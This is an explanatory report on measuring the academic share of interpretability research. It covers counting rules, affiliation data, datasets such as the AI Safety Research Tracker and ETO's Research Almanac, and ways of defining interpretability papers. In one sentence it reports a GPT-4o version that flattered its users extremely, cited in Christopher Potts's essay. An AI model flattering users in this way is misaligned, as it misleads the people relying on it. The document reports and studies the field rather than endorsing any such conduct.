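# Measuring the academic share of interpretability publications by author affiliation

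## What the academic share is and why people want to know it

Interpretability is research that explains how an AI model produces its outputs. Universities, the companies that train the models, startups, nonprofits and training programmes all do this research. The academic share of interpretability publications is the proportion of a defined set of papers credited to universities under a stated counting rule. Counts usually rely on affiliation, the institution an author names on a paper or in an online profile.

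Interpretability research exists because modern AI models are neural networks that learn their abilities in training. Developers design the training process but do not write the abilities by hand. In a review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do.

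### What an interpretability study looks like

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two whole numbers between 0 and 99. Anyone can download these three language models, which each have between six and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). The models got between 77% and 98% of the 10,000 possible sums right, so they could add well enough for their method to be worth studying.

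The two researchers found that numbers inside the models lie on a shape like a coiled spring. A number's position along the spring corresponds to its size. The turns of the coil repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, so they encode properties such as whether the number is even and what its last digit is. To add two numbers, a model combines their coils into a coil for the answer, much like turning the hand of a clock, and its later layers extract the answer from that coil.

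The coil shape could still be a coincidence, so the researchers tested it with activation patching. They ran GPT-J on one sum and saved its activations, the model's internal values. Then they ran it on a different sum, replaced the new activations with the saved ones, and measured how far this moved the model back towards the first answer. At the best layer, pasting in the full saved activations raised the model's raw score for that answer by 8.34, and pasting in only the coil's approximation of them raised it by 7.21. The coil explains addition well, but it did worse than a generic statistical summary on integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and a small algebra problem, so it only partly explains the model's arithmetic.

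Both authors gave MIT as their affiliation. Any counting rule would credit this paper to a university.

The study belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies a model's internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts work as mechanistic interpretability only if it engages with the model's internals and establishes cause and effect by intervening on them. Explainable AI (XAI) is an older and broader field, and much of it explains a single decision by ranking the inputs. For instance, a saliency map highlights the pixels that influenced an image classifier, and the tools SHAP and LIME score how much each input contributed. Such a ranking does not show what the model computed between input and output.

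The border is blurry in practice. Sharkey and colleagues reserve "mechanistic" for work on how a model solves a whole class of problems. They exclude work on models simple enough to read directly and work on why a model made one particular decision. Other researchers use the word differently. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes two communities, one that began with vision models and one in natural language processing, and notes that academics have not broadly adopted the term. A search for "mechanistic" would therefore tend to miss university papers in particular.

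### Who publishes

The review by Sharkey and colleagues shows how mixed the field is. Its title page lists 29 authors, nine of whom give a university as their affiliation. Five work at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, with three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. Six, including both lead authors, are from Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. Four are from the nonprofits EleutherAI, FAR AI, METR and Timaeus, two are from the startups Goodfire and Leap Laboratories, two are from small research groups, and one is from MATS.

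MATS is a training fellowship in which newcomers do research for some months under a mentor who usually works elsewhere. In its winter 2025 round, MATS supported about 80 fellows with around 40 mentors over ten weeks. It deliberately reduced the proportion of interpretability projects in that round and took on more work on evaluations and oversight, so one programme's choice of mentors can shift the mix of institutions in later papers. Some fellows go on to found their own institutions. One from the summer 2024 round co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools and also appears on that title page. The last group is independent researchers, who name no institution.

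Companies have played an unusual role in the field's history. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic programmes for understanding everything inside a network. Olah pursued it at Google, OpenAI and then Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive. Amodei acknowledges that his view is influenced by what he saw at those three companies. Barez and colleagues trace the field much further back, to Geoffrey Hinton's work on distributed representations in 1986 and Jeffrey Elman's analyses of small networks in 1991.

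### Where the papers appear

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The three largest general ones are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Their main programmes are fully reviewed and very large. In 2025 NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, about a quarter. The term "the main conference" needs defining, because the December 2026 NeurIPS meeting has a Main Track, an Evaluations & Datasets Track and a Journal Track. NeurIPS (2026) announced 88 papers for the Journal Track that journals had already accepted.

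Workshops are smaller specialist meetings attached to a conference. NeurIPS (2026) lists 102 of them for this December, including "Interpretability as a Science" and "XAI4Science". The most relevant one here is the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which has run at ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, put attendance at the 2025 edition at more than 600. Submissions have grown faster than reviewers can comfortably handle. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, report that they rose from 143 to 320 to 801 over the three editions. The share of papers with a single author rose from about 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026. Arditi and colleagues suspect that AI writing and coding tools explain part of the growth in submissions, but they do not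 try to separate this from the field's natural expansion.

The call for papers in *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) describes the workshop as non-archival and open to work at any stage. Authors can present early results there and later submit the finished paper to a main conference, so a count that doesn't check for duplicates will include the same work twice.

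Many papers also circulate as preprints, which authors post online before or instead of peer review. Companies also publish on their own websites, as Anthropic did with its study of Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Amodei, the company found over 30 million features in that study, internal patterns that correspond to concepts a person can recognise. Any description of the field has to include this material. The overview chart in the survey by Barez and colleagues uses different colours for formally published work and research that has not been peer reviewed.

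### Why people want the number

Many people who follow machine learning worry that companies have come to dominate it, and want to know whether interpretability is an exception. The answer depends on what "dominate" means. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) tabulates earlier studies of AI as a whole. In one, by Färber and Tampakis, universities were far ahead by number of papers, with about 72,000 from educational institutions alone, 3,800 joint papers and 1,500 from companies alone. Another found that papers by industrial teams were more likely to be highly cited and proposed more state-of-the-art models. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that roughly 80% of joint papers since about 2012 have had an academic first author.

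A high academic share would not by itself make interpretability exceptional, because most AI papers come from universities. A useful comparison needs a baseline counted in the same way, at the same venues and in the same years. Mechanistic interpretability grew partly out of company research, so companies could account for a larger share of its papers than of machine learning papers in general.

Funders have a more practical interest. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) argue that a government or foundation that ignores companies' research may duplicate it and miss the chance to fund different approaches. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Mechanistic interpretability made up 19 of them, the second-largest category, and was not among the areas they expected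 companies to neglect. They warn that funders cannot identify good grants from this survey alone.

The academic share gives funders who know only what companies are doing some of the information they lack. But it is easy to read too much into a high share, which might mean that universities are managing without help or that grants to them are working. Telling these apart requires knowing who funded the papers, which affiliations do not show.

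The share also bears on who can check companies' claims about their own models. Amodei hopes developers will one day examine a model before release much as a doctor uses a brain scan, and he sets Anthropic the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. If a company offers the results of such an examination as evidence of safety, someone outside the company has to be able to judge them. Delaney and colleagues argue that companies may have an incentive to design safety evaluations that are too easy to pass, and that work by others provides a check. The same incentive would apply to interpretability once a release depended on it.

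Academics already do some of this checking in public. Christopher Potts of Stanford is enthusiastic about the field, but in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) he wrote that it had not come close to making AI safer. His example was a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users extremely. As far as the public knows, OpenAI found and fixed the problem by observing behaviour and adjusting training, without analysing the model's internals. Potts prepared the essay for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised.

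However, the share is a crude measure of the capacity to check. It indicates who has the skills, not who has access, and Barez and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot see or alter the activations of a deployed model. A university affiliation also does not guarantee openness. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) compared how often academic and industry-affiliated papers documented things like code and data at five AI conferences over 11 years. Industry-affiliated papers documented them more often in 200 of 378 comparisons and academic papers in 177, with one tie.

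### Does the field suit universities?

Delaney and colleagues suggest that academia may be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability, which is a reason to expect a high academic share. They reason that developing better techniques does not require the largest models, which academics sometimes cannot get, and that the work lends itself to papers, which academic careers reward. Amodei agrees, calling the field "a natural fit for academic and independent researchers" because it resembles basic science and much of it does not need huge computing resources. He has an interest in this view because his company benefits from a larger field and recruits from it.

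The addition study fits the argument well, because two people at one university did it using models that were already free to download. The study of Claude 3 Sonnet does not fit, because only Anthropic could examine that model's internals. How far the argument holds probably depends on how similar small open models are to the largest closed ones.

Amodei reports "substantial cultural resistance" to mechanistic interpretability in academia. He also mentions a story, which he qualifies with "if true", that ICML rejected a popular workshop on weak grounds. Potts writes that people in the field are used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Neither gives numbers, and the growth in workshop submissions suggests that any resistance has not kept many people away.

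If academics need conference papers for their careers and company researchers do not, a count of conference papers will favour universities even when both do equal amounts of research. Secrecy is a smaller worry in interpretability than elsewhere in AI safety. Delaney and colleagues consider mechanistic interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, whereas research on defending models against attack can help attackers. They add that companies also have mundane reasons not to publish, such as the effort of writing a paper.

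### A fraction with choices in both halves

The academic share is a fraction:

academic share = credit that goes to universities ÷ number of papers in the set

Neither half is simply there to be looked up. The denominator depends on which papers belong in the set, and the numerator on what counts as a university and how much of each paper it gets. Published counts seldom settle these questions for interpretability, since most of them cover AI safety or machine learning as a whole. Anyone who wants the number has to make the following choices, most easily in this order:

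1. **Topic.** Does the set include only mechanistic work, or also saliency maps, SHAP and the rest of XAI?
2. **Venues and years.** Main conferences, workshops and preprints draw on different groups of authors, and the same work can appear in more than one of them.
3. **Affiliations and sectors.** Someone has to read the institutions off each paper and sort them into types. MATS and Apollo Research are not universities, but neither are they frontier developers.
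4. **Counting rule.** The review by Sharkey and colleagues can count as one academic paper, as about a third of one (nine authors of 29), or as none, because researchers at Apollo led it.
5. **Authors with several ties.** In the survey by Barez and colleagues, Fazl Barez gives both Oxford and the startup Martian, and Belinda Li gives both MIT and Anthropic. Online profiles can add more, since NeurIPS tells authors to enter every affiliation, down to a 20% consulting job or a sabbatical.
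6. **Company work outside the venues.** A count can leave out what companies put only on their own websites, or estimate it separately.
7. **Error.** Misread affiliations and misjudged topics both move the result, so the share needs a margin as well as a value.

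## What the existing counts show

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the academic share of interpretability papers under any counting rule. Some researchers have identified interpretability papers without checking the authors' affiliations, and others have sorted papers by institution across a much wider field than interpretability.

*Unboxing the Black Box* searched Web of Science, a large database of scholarly publications, for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. It does not break these totals down by sector. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop alone received 143 submissions in 2024, so such a search probably misses most of the field. Arditi and colleagues had access to every submission to that workshop and analysed AI-written text and solo authorship, but did not report affiliations. Srinivas, in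 *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, describes a survey that sorted XAI papers at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR by type of contribution and found that most accepted papers propose new methods.

Two studies looked at companies, but neither can give a share for universities in general. Delaney and colleagues found 19 company papers on mechanistic interpretability, but there is no matching count for universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with only six universities.

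That leaves indirect evidence, from AI safety papers and from machine learning as a whole.

### The AI Safety Research Tracker

The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset from July 2026, comes closest. Its makers collected every paper that the main programmes of ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026, and those of NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. That made 55,794 papers. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes:

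- AI safety, meaning risks from advanced or misaligned systems
- truthfulness, reliability and XAI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model then gave each safety paper one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to it.

It classed 2,328 papers as AI safety, or 4.2% of the total. The yearly number rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, from 101 papers to 370.

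Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, or 28% of the safety papers and 1.2% of all papers accepted at the three conferences. In 2023 it overtook adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a model.

These conferences almost certainly published more than 657 papers on interpretability in the broad sense. XAI is a separate class, so the count probably leaves out papers on saliency maps. Each safety paper also gets only one topic, so a paper that uses a model's activations to detect lying might be counted under "scheming and deception" instead.

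In a second analysis, the makers looked for the organisations behind the safety papers. They listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then searched for those names on each paper's first page and in its acknowledgements. A language model classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention, and labelled one organisation per paper as "primary", meaning the presumed lead. Of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text the makers could retrieve, about 600 had a confirmed link to a name on the list.

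Which organisations rank highest depends on the counting rule. Under lead attribution, MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Quebec with close university ties, with 46, and Google DeepMind with 42. If a paper counts for every organisation its authors are affiliated with, Google DeepMind has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Google DeepMind therefore led about two in five of the papers its researchers worked on. The people who compiled the counts attribute this to company researchers often co-authoring and mentoring work that other institutions lead.

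Their attribution rules also favour some institutions. A company counts as a paper's lead only if its authors led the work, but a training programme counts even if its name appears only in the acknowledgements. One Google DeepMind researcher among university authors is therefore not enough to credit the company. The makers say they were deliberately lenient with non-corporate organisations. They credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored, but made no such allowance for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Only six papers separate first and third place, so stricter rules could easily change the order.

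Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have 232 appearances in the any-affiliation figures, so at most about 10% of the safety papers had an author from any of the three. The share is lower if some papers had authors from more than one. These figures cover safety as a whole, and the share for interpretability could be higher or lower.

The data files and code are public, so anyone can look up which of the 657 interpretability papers have a link. This would not give the academic share, because the search looked for names on a list of safety organisations, not for universities in general.

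### Why "not linked" does not mean "academic"

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. The 2019 share means little, since a single paper would change it by 11 percentage points. But most of the growth since then came from papers with no such link, which rose from 4 to 804, while linked papers rose from 5 to 150.

It is tempting to read those 804 papers as university work. The list does not allow this, because it mixes different kinds of institution and leaves many companies out. Some typical cases:

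| Who wrote the paper | Linked? | University work? |
|---|---|---|
| A university group with a grant from a listed funder | Yes | Yes |
| Professors and students at Mila | Yes | Yes |
| A doctoral student on a MATS fellowship, with a company mentor | Yes | Partly |
| A university group with no listed ties | No | Yes |
| Engineers at a company that is not on the list | No | No |

The first case is probably common. The foundation Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, a fifth of all the linked papers. The next most frequent philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appear in 10 and 8. A grant doesn't show where the authors work, and many of these papers may come from universities.

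The last case matters just as much, because a list of safety organisations is unlikely to include banks, chipmakers or phone companies, which also employ machine-learning researchers who publish. Treating every unlinked paper as academic would therefore include some non-academic papers and miss the academic papers that are linked to a listed organisation. The dataset does not show which error is larger.

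The makers also acknowledge that their number of linked papers is a lower bound. They estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, partly because they read only the first page and the start of the acknowledgements. If they missed a tenth of the linked papers too, the true number would be about 670 instead of 600, which would not change the overall result much. They also could not retrieve 45 of the 2026 papers, whose titles had changed between submission and publication.

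The tracker's choice of venues is a larger limit, because it leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up much of AI safety research. Its makers recommend reading it as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not as a study of the safety field itself.

### The Research Almanac

The Research Almanac, a free dashboard from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), covers far more publications and uses a much looser definition. It draws on a database of hundreds of millions of articles.

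ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what they should in real-world use, with few harmful side effects. The definition includes explainability, robustness, bias, fairness, testing, and cooperation between people and AI systems. Staff labelled sample articles by this definition, and ETO then trained a classifier on those labels to find safety research among its English-language AI articles. ETO calls the definition "broad by design" and asks readers to treat the numbers as estimates.

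The latest table covers 2019 to 2024 and lists 11,829 articles by authors at American organisations, or 21% of the total. That implies a total of about 56,000 articles, roughly 24 times the tracker's count. The table does not count explainability articles separately.

ETO uses any-author counting. According to ETO's *Documentation*, an article counts once for every organisation with at least one author on it, however many authors that organisation has. The ten organisations with the most articles are:

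| Organisation | Type | Articles | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | University | 646 | 90.3 |
| Tsinghua University | University | 588 | 56.5 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Government research body | 494 | 50.9 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | University | 452 | 73.5 |
| Stanford University | University | 445 | 71.1 |
| University of California, Berkeley | University | 412 | 84.4 |
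| Google | Company | 363 | 199.5 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | University | 358 | 53.0 |
| Technical University of Munich | University | 340 | 27.5 |
| Microsoft | Company | 326 | 99.7 |

Seven of the ten organisations are universities and two are companies. This is weak evidence of academic dominance, because the ten together account for at most 8% of the articles. The rest come from organisations with fewer than 326 articles each, or from authors whose institution ETO does not know. A list of the biggest producers also favours large institutions, so a university with hundreds of research groups can top it even if companies as a sector publish a good deal.

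ETO also ranks companies separately. The top ten are Google, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Tencent, Alibaba, Meta, Robert Bosch, Nvidia and Baidu. Baidu is tenth with 76 articles in six years, so Anthropic and OpenAI, which are not in the top ten, can have no more than 76 each. This fits the tracker, where OpenAI appears on 74 safety papers and Anthropic on 51 over a slightly longer period.

Their absence is weak evidence about how much research they do. IBM and Bosch rank high partly because the definition is broad enough to include the reliability of ordinary industrial systems. ETO also warns that companies may never write up some of their research, or may do so only in places its database does not cover.

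ETO also lists the articles that were among the most-cited 10% of their year. A third of Google's articles belong to that group (119 of 363), compared with a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's (126 of 646). Ranked by these articles alone, Google rises from seventh place to third. Weighting papers by citations would therefore give companies a larger share than a plain count does.

Missing affiliations are a more serious problem. ETO includes articles with no known institution in its overall total but cannot count them for any organisation. Every organisation's share is therefore somewhat too low, and ETO does not state how many articles are affected.

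ETO's rankings can change between editions. The first edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, listed Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the biggest producers. A year later, *Still a drop in the bucket* used data for 2018 to 2023 and put Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford at the top. In the current edition, Google is seventh.

The American share fell from 30% to 21% between the last two editions, although they overlap in five of their six years. The implied number of American articles fell from about 13,500 to 11,829, while the total grew. Research itself could hardly have changed that much in one year. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate affiliation data and a revised classification of research fields, which are likelier causes. A change in how a database processes affiliations can apparently shift a sector's or country's share by several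 percentage points.

### Company authors in machine learning as a whole

The most careful large count available as a general baseline covers natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. For *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) downloaded the field's main archive and extracted the affiliations from 58,687 papers. They labelled each affiliation by searching for company names and words such as "GmbH" or "University".

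At least one industry author appeared on 27.65% of the papers. The proportion stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Only 2.68% of the papers were written entirely by industry authors.

These numbers give two very different academic shares: about 72% of the papers had no industry author, and about 97% had at least one author from outside industry. Anyone quoting "the academic share of NLP" has to specify which they mean. "Academic" is also used loosely here, since Bosten and Kleinberg grouped research institutes and nonprofits with universities.

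Industry participation also varies widely by venue. Industry authors appeared on 35% of papers at EMNLP and 32% at ACL, the two leading NLP conferences, but on 18% of workshop papers. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest that workshops reward narrow, deep work while the large conferences reward broad technical advances. It is unclear whether this holds for interpretability.

Companies may co-author few papers at less prominent conferences. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) found an industry co-author on 74 of 1,032 papers, or 7.2%, at a Brazilian AI conference. The yearly share rose from 3.6% in 2015 to 7.6% in 2025. A baseline that pooled venues like this with NeurIPS would make almost any specialist field at NeurIPS look dominated by companies.

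#### The conflicting figures for 2017 to 2019

Older figures for the big machine-learning conferences disagree badly. Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos (2021), in *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision*, collected several from blog posts:

| Conference | Papers with an industry author | Original source |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2017 | 20–25% | Andrej Karpathy |
| ICML 2018 | 45% | Dhruv Guliani |
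| ICML and NeurIPS 2019 | 22.2% | Gleb Chuvpilo |

Differences in method are a much more plausible explanation for these counts than industry's presence actually doubling in one year and halving in the next. Kotseruba and colleagues call the studies informal and their data noisy.

Their own data show how easily a gap of this size can arise. They studied 14,686 papers from five computer vision conferences between 2010 and 2019. In 2019, more than 40% of the papers had at least one industry author, but only 17% of the authors worked solely for companies, and another 9% had both a company and an academic affiliation. The industry share that year was therefore over 40% counting papers, but between 17% and 26% counting people. If one of the bloggers counted papers and another counted people, the figures for 2018 and 2019 could both be roughly right.

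In the vision data, the share of papers with some industry involvement rose from under 20% in 2010 to over 40% in 2019. The growth came from joint academic-industry papers, which went from 15% to 37%, while papers by companies alone fluctuated between 2% and 6%. The academic share fell very little under any-author counting, because academics were on nearly all of the additional industry papers.

#### More recent figures

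No published figure appears to cover ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together in 2025 or 2026. The nearest is from *ML Publication Trends* (Lodha, 2025), a student assignment with data up to 2024. Lodha used a language model to label the institutions in 12,887 different affiliation entries as academia or industry. He then counted links between authors and institutions, so an author with two institutions counts twice.

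Across all years in the dataset, industry accounted for 25.3% of the links at ICLR, 23.5% at ICML and 21.3% at NeurIPS. In the most recent years, industry's combined share was roughly 30–35%.

The assignment contains some errors, so its results are usable only as a rough guide. It reports 38,510 papers but only 18,345 author–institution links, which is impossible because every paper has at least one author. The number of missing entries and their stated percentage imply about 184,000 links, so the link count is probably missing a digit. The assignment also calls ICML the most industry-heavy conference, although its own percentages put ICLR first.

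Lodha's measure also goes up if companies put more of their staff on each paper, so the higher recent figure doesn't necessarily mean that companies are on a larger share of papers. A count of papers would avoid this problem. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* recorded whether papers from 2014 to 2024 at these three conferences and two others had at least one industry author, but did so to study how well papers document their methods.

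Definitions of the sectors also vary. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) used a language model to sort AI preprints from 2021 to 2025, with instructions to count research institutes and government laboratories as "academic" and private organisations as "industry". Those instructions might put a nonprofit such as FAR AI in industry, whereas Bosten and Kleinberg would have counted it with the universities. The difference hardly matters in NLP as a whole, but it could change the result considerably in interpretability, where nonprofits and small research groups write a substantial number of papers.

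Far fewer AI papers have company funding than have company authors. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that large technology companies funded about 10% of AI papers on average, and that the industry-funded share fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. A paper can have one tie without the other, since a Google researcher need not acknowledge a Google grant and a professor with such a grant need not list Google as an affiliation. The tracker's "linked" papers combine both kinds of tie, which is another reason not to compare them directly with any of these baselines.

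Still, the baselines give a sense of how large the error could be if we assumed that none of the tracker's unlinked papers had an industry author. If the 804 unlinked safety papers of 2026 had industry authors as often as NLP papers did in 2024, about 270 of them would have at least one, leaving around two thirds with none.

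## Deciding which papers are about interpretability

Two papers from NeurIPS 2025 show why it is hard to decide which papers to count. *GnnXemplar* explains graph neural networks (models that work on linked data such as social networks) by producing rules in ordinary language. *A is for Absorption* studies sparse autoencoders, small extra networks trained to break a model's activations into features a person can recognise. A count of XAI papers would certainly include *GnnXemplar*, but a count of mechanistic interpretability papers would probably include only *A is for Absorption* of the two.

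An online list, *NeurIPS 2026 Interpretability Papers*, includes both of them and 32 others, all from the 2025 meeting despite the heading. It also includes *GaussianFusion*, on combining sensor data in self-driving cars, and a paper on merging infrared and visible images. Neither title suggests a paper about interpretability. The list comes without a selection rule. A count needs one that other people can apply, so that they can tell whether papers like these were included by mistake and repeat the count for another year.

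### Keywords

A keyword search needs only titles, abstracts and a list of words, so one person can run it on tens of thousands of papers. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) began with a keyword search for the XAI survey that Srinivas describes on his blog. They searched abstracts from two editions each of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" and "interpretable". They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers whose main stated subject was the explainability of machine-learning models.

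That left 617 papers, roughly 4% of those accepted. The AI Safety Research Tracker, which puts XAI in a separate class, found only 657 interpretability papers at 23 conferences. Both projects left the final decision to a language model, so most of the difference probably comes from how they define interpretability.

Keywords bring in unrelated work because new models are often promoted as "interpretable." Moshkovitz and colleagues define XAI as explaining a model after the fact, as distinct from designing a model simple enough to read directly. They also used the language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each selected paper. According to its answers, about half of the papers mainly study models that are interpretable by design, and only a quarter mainly study after-the-fact explanations of black boxes. If those answers are right, around half of the set falls outside the survey's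 definition.

Keywords also miss papers that explain a model without naming the field. None of the four words appears in the full title of *A is for Absorption*, in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, or in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. Searching abstracts helps only when the abstract uses one of the words. Adding terms such as "circuit" and "sparse autoencoder" would recover some of these papers, but it would also bring in papers on electronic circuits, and the list would need updating whenever methods change.

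### The subject area on OpenReview

Authors who submit to these conferences through OpenReview choose a primary subject area from a fixed menu. ICLR 2026 had 21 areas, including "interpretability and explainable AI". A dataset on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and data, lists the area of each accepted paper. Filtering by area requires no judgement from the person counting, and anyone can repeat it.

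The weakness is that authors choose an area for their own reasons, perhaps to get reviewers they expect to be sympathetic. Here are four papers from 2026, two from the ICLR dataset and two from the equivalent Hugging Face dataset for ICML:

| Paper | What it does | Area the authors chose |
|---|---|---|
| *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (ICLR) | Separates a language model's computation into parts that people can inspect | Interpretability and explainable AI |
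| *Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning* (ICLR) | Picks training examples by the neurons they activate, to improve performance | Interpretability and explainable AI |
| *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically* (ICML) | Investigates how models store facts internally | Large language models |
| *DenseSteer* (ICML) | Steers small models towards more compact reasoning through their activations | Large language models |

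Sorting papers by subject area classifies the paper on jets correctly. But it wrongly includes the data-selection paper, which uses a model's internals but aims to improve training, and wrongly excludes the one on memory, which is about how models work inside. *DenseSteer* could be counted either way.

ICLR's single area also combines mechanistic work with XAI, so it cannot separate *A is for Absorption* from *GnnXemplar*. ICML's menu has 84 values, and whoever does the count has to decide which qualify.

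Nobody appears to have published a 2026 count for these areas, although the full datasets would give one directly. For the denominator, ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 papers, but its retrospective on the review process does not divide them by area. The tracker's total for the two conferences is 11,979, which implies about 6,600 at ICML.

Accepted papers may also differ from submitted ones. According to *PaperScorer* (2026), NeurIPS and ICML publish only accepted papers on OpenReview, whereas ICLR publishes rejected ones too. Outsiders can therefore use only ICLR to check whether reviewing changes the academic share of a subject area.

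### A language model with a written rubric

A language model can apply a definition that no menu or word list captures, but it needs the title and abstract of every paper and a written rubric with clear instructions for borderline cases. The tracker uses this method. Its rubric would probably put *GnnXemplar* with XAI and *A is for Absorption* with safety, but a different rubric could put both in one class.

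*How much of ML research is about AI safety* calls the boundary between these classes "inherently fuzzy". The tracker's makers revised the prompt several times until the results matched their criteria. They publish the rubric and the model's reasoning for each paper, so a critic can look up a paper and dispute its classification. But the post reports no accuracy test, and because the model reads only abstracts, it will miss interpretability work that appears only in the body of a paper.

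Any such model is also limited in what it can establish. Moshkovitz and colleagues use theirs only to record what papers claim to do. They argue that, without an agreed definition of explainability, a paper's own claim is the only available test of whether it studies the subject. Srinivas writes in a footnote that a paper becomes an interpretability paper by saying that it is one. Under this test, the same experiment would be classified differently if a company called it "model debugging" and a university group called it "interpretability".

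Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. Those answers were about papers already in the set, so the check does not show whether the set included the right papers.

### Expert reading

Experts can recognise interpretability work that goes by another name, and they can check the full paper when the abstract is unclear. They also need a written definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety* describes how staff refined their definition over several rounds of trial annotation.

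Reading the abstracts for ICLR 2026 alone would take one person about 180 hours, at two minutes each. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, instead looked for whole clusters of related research on interpretability. This saves reading, but it also includes any unrelated papers in the chosen clusters.

Experts also choose papers to suit their own purposes. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a review of AI safety research, lists 33 papers on reverse engineering, 9 on extracting hidden knowledge from models and 11 on detecting lies and deception. *GnnXemplar* would not obviously fit in that section. The review's compilers admit that the section "isn't very conceptually clean".

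For a count of thousands of papers, it makes sense to find candidates with a broad keyword search combined with the subject area, have a language model classify them using a published rubric, and have experts review a sample and the borderline cases.

### The dispute over "mechanistic"

Anyone who wants to count only mechanistic work has to define a word that researchers use in at least four ways. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish them as follows:

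- **Narrow technical:** research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a model.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights or activations.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
- **Broad cultural:** all interpretability research, especially on language models.

Their example of a mechanism is the induction head. When a language model reads "ABABA" and predicts "B", some of its components detect an earlier "A" and others attend to what came after it. This explanation meets the narrow technical definition. A study that merely observes that a neuron is active whenever the text mentions food meets only the broad definition, because nobody has intervened to see whether the neuron matters.

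Some researchers want an even stricter test that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Most early work in the field would fail it, including work on induction heads, which are only one step on the path. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also requires causal explanations of the end-to-end process, and it excludes "concept-based interpretability". Moshkovitz and colleagues classify sparse autoencoders as concept-based explanations. Combining the two schemes would therefore exclude *A is for Absorption*, a paper on sparse autoencoders, from mechanistic interpretability, although most researchers would expect it to be included.

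The field's own workshop, by contrast, has broadened its definition. Its 2024 organisers described the subject as reverse engineering the algorithms inside neural networks. For 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno call it "the study of how neural networks function", which could cover a good deal of deep learning.

#### How two communities came to share a subject

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to a historical accident. Olah introduced the term in 2020, when machine learning was mostly about images and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. His group studied circuits, the small sub-networks that carry out a task. This was new in computer vision, and he wanted to distinguish it from saliency maps.

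NLP researchers had been analysing what networks learn about language since at least 2016. They founded a workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and the ACL conference added a track on the subject in 2020. When mechanistic interpretability researchers turned to language models in 2021, they took up questions that NLP researchers were already studying, often with similar methods.

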